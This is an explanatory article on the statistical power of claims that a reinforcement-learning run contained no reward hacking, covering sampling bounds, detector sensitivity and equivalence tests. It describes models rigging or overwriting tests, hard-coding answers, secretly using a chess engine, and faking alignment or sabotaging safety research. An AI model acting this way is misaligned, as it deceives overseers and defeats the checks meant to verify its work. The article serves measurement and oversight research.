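# Statistical power behind claims that a training run produced no reward hacking

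## What a claim of no reward hacking asserts

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that whatever scored well becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it to teach coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. A program or another AI model, known as the grader, usually does the scoring. The grader can only measure a stand-in for what people want, such as passing a set of tests for working code or a good user rating for a helpful conversation, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Reward hacking occurs when the model exploits the gap between the stand-in and the real goal to get a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

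Developers and researchers sometimes report that they found no reward hacking in a training run, meaning one execution of reinforcement learning from a starting model to a final model under one recipe. Such reports matter because models that learn to reward hack can also misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding tasks in training also pretended to agree with their trainers' aims and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, and because of it, cheating on a unit test may be a sign of broader problems in the model.

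Later work supports the result, though hacking in training does not always lead to other misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated it on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, and did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models also learned to hack consistently, but the spread to other misbehaviour varied a good deal between models and tests.

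### How a hack earns reward

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small language models on programming problems in an environment with a deliberate loophole. (An environment is a family of tasks that share software, tools and a grader.) The model reads a problem and writes Python code. One attempt at one task is an episode, and its written record is the transcript. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but never shows that function. The grader then pays:

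reward = 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes the real tests *or* the loophole check.

The loophole check runs whatever run_tests() the model has written. A model can therefore earn 3.5 either by solving the problem or by writing a wrong solution and a run_tests() that approves anything.

The training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem with one another, usually 16 at a time in these experiments. If fifteen compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and one overwrites the tests and earns 3.5, the average is about 0.69 and the hack is nearly four standard deviations above it. The algorithm then makes the hack more likely and the behaviour in the other fifteen attempts slightly less likely. It would reinforce a correct solution with the same reward in the same way. Over many steps, a rare hack can come to dominate the run, which Deng and colleagues date from the first step at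 which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

### What counts as a hack

Overwriting the tests is easy to classify as reward hacking. Other behaviors are harder to classify, and whether they count affects the hack rate, which is the share of episodes in a stated population that contain reward hacking.

Formal definitions of reward hacking are hard to apply to a real training run. Skalse and colleagues offered the first in 2022. As *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) restates it, a proxy reward is unhackable only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This is a property of two reward functions, so nobody can determine it from a single transcript. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) apply the idea to behaviour, defining a hack as anything that raises the proxy reward while lowering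 the true one. This works in their experiments because they wrote both rewards. A developer with a real training run has no true reward to consult, and if they had one, they would presumably be training on it.

What remains is judgement about the designer's intent, and reasonable judgements give very different rates. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents hard programming problems, with the test files in plain view and open to editing. They sorted the misconduct into types. An agent that hard-codes writes in the expected answers to the known tests. An agent with a heuristic solution does some real work, for instance by solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed guess for large ones. Adding up their categories for the 145 problems with sound tests gives these rates:

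| What counts as a hack | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers only | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| The above, plus altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| The above, plus heuristic solutions | 1.4% | 22.8% | 0.7% |
| The above, plus deleted test files | 1.4% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

Claude Code's rate rises elevenfold down the column, although the transcripts are the same under every definition. Gemini CLI has a clean result only on the narrowest definition. Gabor and colleagues use a definition that extends no further than altered tests. They treat heuristic solutions as undesirable but arguably a best effort, and they think Gemini deleted the files because of a trained tendency to tidy up. Both judgments are defensible, but a reader who sees only the headline rate will not know about them.

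A claim of no reward hacking also depends on whether failed attempts count as hacks. Deng and colleagues count an attempt as a hack if its home-made tests are rigged, even when the rigging earns nothing or the solution is correct. In a second environment, where the grader checks only the examples printed in the prompt, they count an attempt only if it passes every printed example and fails every other test, so a half-right algorithm that happens to fit the examples is not counted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes agents that tried to read the answers to a coding contest from files that held no answers. METR counted these attempts as hacks but acknowledged that it is unclear whether they amount to cheating.

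Another nine problems in *EvilGenie* were flawed because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. An honest solution had almost no chance of passing on some of the nine.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess task in which the prompt told OpenAI's model Astra that the test measured "your ability" at chess, and a chess engine was within reach. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. It used the engine in 0 of 5 attempts when Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, and in 1 of 10 when the prompt simply said "your own reasoning". Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long replied in the comments that people who rely on an AI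 cannot try out every phrasing first, and need to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. Long's argument is stronger for training runs, because the grader would reward engine use however the model understood the rule, and training would reinforce it. Still, a developer who counts only knowing violations could report few or no hacks from Hoang's first 20 attempts.

A count can also be narrower because the review looked for only one kind of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, where the model follows the scoring rules but misses their purpose, from loosely built environments, where it exploits a bug or escapes the task, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A review that looks only for tampering and escapes will miss most of the hacks that flawed rewards produce.

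### Four claims in one sentence

Even after the developer has decided what counts as reward hacking, "We found no reward hacking in this run" can mean four things, which differ in their population (everything the claim is about) and in what counts as a single observation.

The *zero claim* is that no episode in the run contains a hack. The population is every episode of the run, each episode is one observation, and a single hack refutes the claim. This standard is demanding because a run can contain many episodes. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected contain more than 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 per run, and their largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

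The *rate claim* is that the hack rate in this run is below some figure, such as one in a thousand. The population and the observation are the same as for the zero claim, but the rate claim can be true even if a few hacks occurred, and a random sample of episodes can support it. It needs a stated denominator. Biddulph and Carroll compute hack rates only over test cases in which a hack is possible, which is every case in one of their environments and half the cases in the other two. In those two, a reported rate of 10 percent would be 5 percent over all cases. A developer could lower the figure further by adding tasks that cannot be hacked.

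The *model claim* is that the final model does not hack on new tasks. Its population is all the attempts the final model would make at tasks of some stated kind, and one observation is one such attempt. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for training and calls the same sort of conduct in deployment "deployment-time specification gaming". The distinction matters because a model can hack throughout training and still rarely hack when tested afterward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models exploited a loophole in nearly 100 percent of training attempts while the prompt contained an extra sentence. Once the researchers removed that sentence for testing, hacking almost vanished. Golechha and colleagues saw one model learn to hack and then stop before training ended.

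The hack rate also depends on the kind of task. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of its attempts across one suite of tasks, and in every attempt at one task from another suite. The rate depends on what counts as one attempt, too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) counts a series of several games as one observation and labels it a hack if any game in it contains one. A model that cheated in one game of every three-game series would have a hack rate of 100 percent by series and 33 percent by game.

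The *recipe claim* is that the recipe does not produce hacking when someone repeats it. The population is all the runs the recipe could generate, and one observation is an entire run. A developer with one clean run therefore has a sample of one, even if that run contains millions of episodes. When Deng and colleagues repeated a recipe, changing only the random seed, hacking took over at different times. The median takeover time in five runs differed from the median in five more runs of the same recipe by 24 percent on average. Jose and Stastny trained four or five models per condition to account for this variation, and they warn that pooling test samples across runs can understate how much the runs differ.

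*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives an example of a careful negative finding. It tests a method for preventing reward hacking and reports no hacks under one variant of the method. Its discussion also notes that most results come from a single seed, that training was far shorter than in the original experiments, and that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack".

The zero claim entails the rate claim. No other pair is linked in this way, and evidence for one claim can be nearly worthless for another. Developers also make a related fifth claim, which is about the training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used a "hack agent" to probe its training environments and repaired them until the agent could find no more exploits. This result covers only what one attacker could find. The model in training gets many more tries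 and may find exploits the attacker missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also reports an audit of its environments before training, followed by 305 environment fixes merged during the run. Some repaired broken tasks, but others closed leaks of the answers.

### The statistical vocabulary

Unless reviewers examine the whole population, their evidence comes from the sample they did examine. A clean result is a test or review that found no reward hacking. Its strength as evidence about the rest of the population depends on the size of the sample, how the reviewers drew it, and how well they could recognise a hack.

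A test can wrongly fail a clean run or wrongly pass a run that contains hacking. Which of these is the type I error and which is the type II error depends on the test's starting assumption. If the tester assumes there is no hacking, passing a run that contains it is the type II error, which happens easily when the review is small. The tester can instead assume that the hack rate exceeds a margin, the largest rate declared acceptable before testing. Passing a run whose rate exceeds the margin is then the type I error, and the tester fixes its probability in advance, usually at 5 percent.

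Power is the probability that a test reaches its intended conclusion when that conclusion is true. For a test meant to detect hacking, it is the probability of detecting hacking that occurred. For a test meant to show that the hack rate is below a margin, it is the probability of showing this when the rate is below that margin. If a test has little power to detect hacking, finding none is weak evidence that none occurred, because the test would probably have found none even if some had.

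The upper bound is the highest hack rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95 percent. That percentage describes the method. If testers repeated the test many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5 percent of the repetitions. A clean sample always leaves an upper bound above zero, so it never supports the claim of a zero hack rate by itself.

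All of this assumes that hacks can be recognized. The detector, which may be a hidden test, a rule, an AI judge or a person, decides whether a transcript contains a hack. Its sensitivity (often called "recall" in machine-learning papers) is the share of real hacks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of hack-free transcripts that it leaves unflagged. In a run of 59,000 episodes, 59 of which contain a hack, a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag about 47 of the hacks, miss about 12, and wrongly flag about 590 hack-free transcripts. Low specificity gives reviewers more transcripts to check, but low sensitivity is more dangerous here because it makes a run look cleaner than it is.

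The labels behind these figures are themselves slightly unreliable. Biddulph and Carroll had two people label the same responses under the same written rules, and the two agreed on 93 percent of the labels. The AI judges agreed with the people on 88 percent.

### Three senses of "canary"

To measure sensitivity, a developer needs transcripts already known to contain hacks. A *planted hack* is such a transcript, mixed in with the others to see whether the detector flags it. People sometimes call these canaries, but the word has at least two other uses in the field.

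A *canary task* tests the model rather than the detector. The tester plants a chance to cheat and watches whether the model takes it. Roth and colleagues, for example, hide a file with the solution to a puzzle where the model can find it, and their software flags any attempt to read the file. If the model leaves such files alone, that supports the model claim but doesn't show whether the detector used on the training transcripts works.

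A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that test creators put in their documents so that model developers can recognise the text and filter it out of their training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. Privacy researchers deliberately insert similar strings into training data and check later whether the model has memorised them. Canary strings help keep a test's answers out of training, but they do not detect reward hacking.

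## How many clean cases support a given bound

Suppose reviewers use an error-free detector to check a random sample of episodes from a training run and find no reward hacking. The upper bound on the hacking rate then depends on how many episodes they checked and how much confidence they want. The calculation assumes that they chose the sample size in advance and that the episodes are independent, so a hack in one doesn't change the probability of a hack in another. In practice, episodes from one run often resemble each other and detectors miss some hacks. Both problems weaken a clean result, so the sample sizes below are minimums.

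### From a clean sample to an upper bound

If the hack rate is p, the probability that n independent, randomly drawn episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. At a hack rate of 1 percent, 100 episodes are all clean about 37 percent of the time, so 100 clean episodes do little to rule that rate out. With 300 episodes, that probability falls to 4.9 percent.

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur exactly 5 percent of the time:

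(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would make a clean sample rarer still. A tester who has a rate in mind and wants the sample size can solve the same equation for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a rate of 1 percent, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07, so the tester needs 299 clean cases. The table gives the number for other rates and confidence levels.

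| Hack rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent confidence only doubles the number of clean cases needed, but ruling out a rate one-tenth as large multiplies it by ten.

Researchers in several fields use the same formula. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to software that flags AI-written text. Showing that the software's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent would take 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm. In *CORE-RL* (2026), 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify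 a failure rate of at most 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. Veterinary researchers use such calculations to show that a herd is free of a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains that they call the rate they want to rule out the "design prevalence".

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The upper bound after n clean cases is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from that article, a new contrast agent for radiology. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8 percent. The old agent caused such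 reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, so the new agent's risk could still have been twelve times as high.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, but only for series of more than 30 cases. With 10 cases, the rule gives an upper bound of 30 percent, while the exact formula gives 26 percent. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

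Some of the clean results on reward hacking are weak by this measure. Hoang found no use of the engine in 5 chess attempts once the prompt defined "your own ability", which gives an upper bound of 45 percent. Gabor and colleagues found that Gemini CLI hard-coded no answers on 145 sound problems. That gives an upper bound of 2.0 percent, about the same as the 2.1 percent they observed in Claude Code.

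When reviewers find hacks, they can use the more general method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k hacks in n cases, the upper bound is the hack rate at which a sample of n cases would contain k or fewer hacks 5 percent of the time. With k = 0, this reduces to the formula above. Auditors use a table of such limits when they check a sample of a company's records for deviations from procedure. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, the limit for 300 records is 1.0 percent if the auditor finds no deviations, 1.6 percent after one, 2.1 percent after two and 5.6 percent after ten.

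Statistical software often reports a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which leaves 2.5 percent at each end instead of 5 percent at one. After a clean sample, its upper limit is about 3.7/n. Two developers with identical data can therefore publish correctly labeled "95 percent" bounds that differ by almost a quarter.

### The cost of demanding zero hacks

A test that requires 299 clean cases will rarely pass a model whose hack rate is 1 percent or more, but it will also fail many acceptable models. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, the probability that all 299 cases are clean is 0.995^299, or about 22 percent, so the model would fail nearly four times in five.

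*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester fixes a threshold p0, runs n independent trials, counts the successes k, and decides whether the data justify concluding that the true rate is below p0. The paper derives exact tests for any sample size, along with power curves, which plot the probability of reaching that conclusion against the true rate. For the test with 299 cases and no hacks allowed, power is 22 percent at a true rate of 0.5 percent and 74 percent at 0.1 percent. It reaches 80 percent, a common target, only when the true rate is about 0.075 percent, or one-thirteenth of the threshold.

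Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

The remedy is to test a larger sample and allow some hacks. The tester chooses a sample size n and a maximum number of hacks c to meet two conditions. A model with a hack rate at the 1 percent limit must pass at most 5 percent of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.5 percent must pass at least 80 percent of the time. Each row below gives the smallest sample that meets the first condition.

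| Hacks allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing at 0.5% | Chance of passing at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99% |

The smallest design that meets both conditions allows 12 hacks in 1,941 cases, six and a half times as many cases as the zero-hack test. For a limit of 0.1 percent and a true rate of 0.05 percent, the same power requires about 19,400 cases. A developer who expects a rate far below the limit needs far fewer cases. If the true rate is one-tenth of the limit, allowing a single hack raises the chance of passing from 74 to 92 percent.

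Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an approximate formula for the case where the true failure rate is about half the limit. With a 5 percent risk of passing a model at the limit and 80 percent power, it becomes

n ≥ (1.645 √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p)))² / (p0 − p)²

which gives 1,990 cases for p0 = 1 percent and p = 0.5 percent, close to the exact answer. Wiesbrock, whose subject is obstacle detection for trains, uses "type 1 error" for rejecting a good system and "type 2 error" for accepting a bad one. This reverses the usual labels for a test meant to show that a rate is below a limit. A tester who overlooked the reversal and entered the customary 5 and 20 percent would get 1,597 cases and a one-in-five chance of passing a model at the limit.

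At a true rate of 0.5 percent, the 1,941 cases in the larger design contain about ten hacks on average, so a model that passes will almost always have hacked at least once. Passing supports the claim about the rate, but the developer can no longer write "we found no reward hacking". The developer must also choose the number of allowed hacks before testing, because extending the sample from 299 cases to 473 after finding one hack gives the model a second chance to pass.

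Drawing separate conclusions about many environments raises a similar problem. If ten environments each had a hack rate of exactly 1 percent, at least one would wrongly pass a 299-case test about 40 percent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent risk by the number of tests. For ten environments, it requires 528 clean cases in each.

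### A run that has already finished

The formulas so far treat every case as a fresh draw from an unlimited supply. This suits the model claim, because the final model could always attempt another task. But a finished run has a fixed number of episodes, and if reviewers never read the same one twice, each review leaves one fewer unread.

Sampling without replacement makes a misleading clean sample less likely. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) gives the example of a vendor who has ten customers, three of them dissatisfied, and questions five. There are 252 ways to choose the five, and 21 of them include no dissatisfied customers, so the survey misses all three 8.3 percent of the time. Five independent draws from a large population with the same 30 percent rate would include no dissatisfied customers 16.8 percent of the time.

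For a run of N episodes of which D contain hacks, the probability that a random sample of n contains none of them is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation holds when hacks are a tiny share of the run. It has a simple reading: each hacked episode has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, and all D of them must stay out.

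Suppose a run had 10 million episodes, and reviewers read 300,000 of them and found no hacks. Each hacked episode had a 97 percent chance of going unread. If the run had 98 hacked episodes, all of them would go unread 5.05 percent of the time, and if it had 99, 4.9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, up to 98 hacked episodes could therefore remain among the unread episodes. The rule of three gives 3/300,000 of 10 million, or 100, so correcting for the share of episodes read hardly matters when that share is 3 percent. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a large collection meet some criterion, uses the rule of three because it errs on the safe side. The correction matters more when reviewers read a large share. If they read half of the 10 million, up to 4 hacked episodes could remain, while the rule of three would allow 6.

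Reviewers can also ask how much they must read to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hack. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, provides software that answers the same question for contaminated patches in a building. As PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling* shows, the chance of finding a single bad item equals the share of items inspected. For a run of 10 million episodes, the requirements are:

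| Hacked episodes in the run | Episodes to read | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 million | 95% |
| 2 | 7.76 million | 78% |
| 10 | 2.59 million | 26% |
| 100 | 295,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 29,900 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | about 3,000 | 0.03% |

A modest sample is enough to find reward hacking that became common, but it provides almost no support for the claim that none occurred. Animal-health researchers face the same difficulty with infections. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states that absolute proof that a population is free of an infection would require a perfect test of every individual, and that this is impossible in practice. A developer who kept every transcript is in a better position than a vet because software can check all of them, so the remaining uncertainty is about what the detector misses.

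A sample must also represent the run. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 percent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Reviewers who read equal numbers of transcripts from every environment can misestimate the run's hack rate in the same way, unless they weight each environment by its share of the run. A sample from the last day of training supports no bound on the hack rate in earlier stages.

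### What a clean result does to the odds

A 95 percent upper bound does not mean that the hack rate has a 95 percent probability of lying below it. To obtain such a probability, a reviewer must first judge how plausible different rates were before the test. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Kaur compares an elevated rate with an acceptable rate, usually half as high. After n clean cases the ratio is

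((1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

A clean sample distinguishes a hack rate of 1 percent from zero much better than from 0.5 percent. For example, 299 clean cases are enough to rule out 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. That result has about a 5 percent chance of occurring if the rate is 1 percent and a 22 percent chance if it is 0.5 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.22. A reviewer who began with even odds between those two rates would still give the higher one an 18 percent probability. If the reviewer had instead begun with even odds between 1 percent and zero, the probability of the higher rate would be under 5 percent.

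How small the ratio needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. In Kaur's analysis, the decision-maker should accept a model when the expected cost of accepting a bad one is no greater than the expected cost of holding back a good one. Rearranged, the requirement is

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds of the elevated rate)

where the cost ratio is the cost of accepting a bad model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. If the first mistake is 100 times as costly and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. Separating 1 percent from 0.5 percent to that standard takes 915 clean cases. For 0.1 percent against 0.05 percent it takes 9,204, and for 0.01 percent against 0.005 percent, 92,097. Good prior evidence reduces the burden. If the acceptable rate were already nine times as likely as the elevated one, 478 clean cases would be enough for the first comparison.

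Kaur also asks when a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 520 cases, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Each entry shows how the result changes the odds in favour of the higher rate.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
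| 0.2% against 0.1% | divided by 1.7 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |

Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result outweighs a single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13 percent, a threshold that falls as the sample grows. This conclusion is easy to misread, because a single failure does not always support the higher rate. A higher rate of 1 percent predicts about five failures in 520 cases, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate. The two results support different rates, with the clean result the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. The comparison is between two nonzero rates, so it has no bearing on the claim that the rate is zero, which a single hack refutes.

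Reviewers who consider every possible rate, instead of only two, need a prior distribution over all of them. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters a great deal after a clean result. For the contrast agent, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives a 95 percent probability that the risk is below 1.8 percent, nearly the same answer as the rule of three. Other priors that statisticians also regard as uninformative give answers much closer to zero. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what doctors already knew. They centre it on the old agent's risk of 0.15 percent and give a 95 percent probability to risks below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95 percent limit falls to 0.11 percent, one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

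A developer could build such a prior from earlier runs that used a similar recipe. The prior would be less trustworthy if the model or environment changed, because a more capable model may find exploits that earlier models missed. Publishing the rule-of-three bound alongside the Bayesian figure would let readers see how much of the reassurance comes from the new data.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as an estimate in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3 percent using the average of an informed Bayesian estimate. The upper bound is a deliberately high figure for the false-positive rate, so it made the disorder seem too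 unlikely. A reviewer who uses the upper bound for a detector that has never raised a false alarm could likewise dismiss the first transcript it flags too readily.

### The objection that a clean result is worth nothing

Some critics give clean results almost no weight. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. Completing a task proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might succeed under other conditions. On this view, no number of clean cases proves that a model cannot hack.

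The argument is strong against claims about ability or about conduct in new settings. But the paper includes an exception for statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as the test. A finished training run fits that exception because reviewers can list every episode and sample from that list. If the claim covers only those episodes, reviewers don't have to assume that the test resembles the real world.

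The model claim has no such protection once it extends beyond the kind of task tested. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model causes harm only on tasks that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of its real use. A clean test would then place no limit on the harm in real use.

Even for tasks of the same kind, the value of a clean result depends on the rate in question. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures, and calls this the false-certification probability:

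| True rate | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result in 520 cases is good evidence against a rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that observing zero events doesn't show that a medical treatment is harmless, and recommends the rule of three for stating how large the risk could still be. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

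Sampling alone becomes impractical at very low rates. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling for a test. Even 100,000 clean results could not halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion clean executions. Training runs differ because millions of episodes already exist, so the limit there is the work of reading them.

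*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes proving that a program works on most of its inputs and sampling only the rest, which reduces the required sample in proportion to the share of inputs left unproven. If a developer could prove that hacking was impossible in 90 percent of a run's episodes, showing a rate below 1 percent in the other 10 percent would establish an overall rate below 0.1 percent. This would take 299 clean cases instead of 2,995. The proof would have to be sound, because the sample would miss any exploit in the excluded episodes.

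Reviewers can also count a more common event. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline cases, raises the measured rate and can make it high enough for a feasible test to detect. For example, reviewers might look for any attempt to tamper with a grader, successful or not. Every success begins with an attempt, so an upper bound on attempts also applies to successes. If reviewers found no attempts and had reason to believe that only one in ten succeeds, the upper bound on successful tampering would be a tenth of the bound on attempts.

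For the model claim, testers can search actively for hacks instead of waiting for them to occur. Kaur measures such a search by how much more often it succeeds against a bad model than against an acceptable one. For example, a campaign might find a failure in 90 percent of bad models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign would then divide the odds of a bad model by nine. The same reduction would take roughly 4,400 clean cases from a fixed set of prompts if bad models hack in 0.1 percent of cases and acceptable ones in 0.05 percent. A campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Testers can measure the success rate against bad models with a positive control, a model known to hack, but they also need an estimate of the rate against acceptable ones. Each campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred attempts,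 because the tester chooses each attempt in light of the earlier ones.

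## Testing whether a hack rate is no higher than a reference

Some claims about reward hacking compare two models or training recipes, for example that a new model hacks no more often than the last one, or that a changed recipe is no worse than the old one. The reference rate is also measured and has its own sampling error, so the comparison usually needs many more cases than bounding a single model's hack rate.

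### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose an old model hacks in 0 of 500 test cases and its successor in 3 of 500. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide three hacks this unevenly between two samples of equal size. All three would land in the same sample about 25 percent of the time, so p is about 0.25. That is far above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference.

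But the 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated with a score method suited to small counts, runs from −0.3 to +1.7 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with either a slight decrease or a substantial increase in hacking. Because the old model produced no hacks, the new one needed at least six to bring p below 0.05. If the new model's true hack rate were 0.6 percent, the test would detect the increase only about 8 percent of the time.

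Medical researchers have long mistaken a failure to detect a difference for evidence that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference its investigators considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

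Repeating small comparisons does not help unless someone pools the results. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but the pooled results of all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 percent. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor and finds no significant difference each time could similarly miss a steady rise in hacking.

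### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is unacceptably large and asks whether the data contradict this. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Schuirmann published in 1987 and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. Let d be the new model's hack rate minus the reference rate, and m the margin. The two null hypotheses are:

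- d ≤ −m: the new model hacks less often, by at least the margin.
- d ≥ m: the new model hacks more often, by at least the margin.

The tester concludes that the rates are equivalent only after rejecting both, each at the 5 percent level. A developer worried about reward hacking has no reason to rule out an improvement, so rejecting d ≥ m is usually enough. Testing that hypothesis alone is called a non-inferiority test. With n independent cases per model, the standard error of the observed difference is

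SE = √( [p_new(1 − p_new) + p_ref(1 − p_ref)] / n )

where p_new and p_ref are the observed hack rates. The new model passes the non-inferiority test if

(p_new − p_ref) + 1.645 × SE < m

Equivalence also requires (p_new − p_ref) − 1.645 × SE > −m. Together, the two conditions require the 90 percent interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and m. Drug regulators usually ask for a 95 percent interval, which lowers the risk of wrongly passing a drug at the margin from 5 to 2.5 percent. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) both follow this practice.

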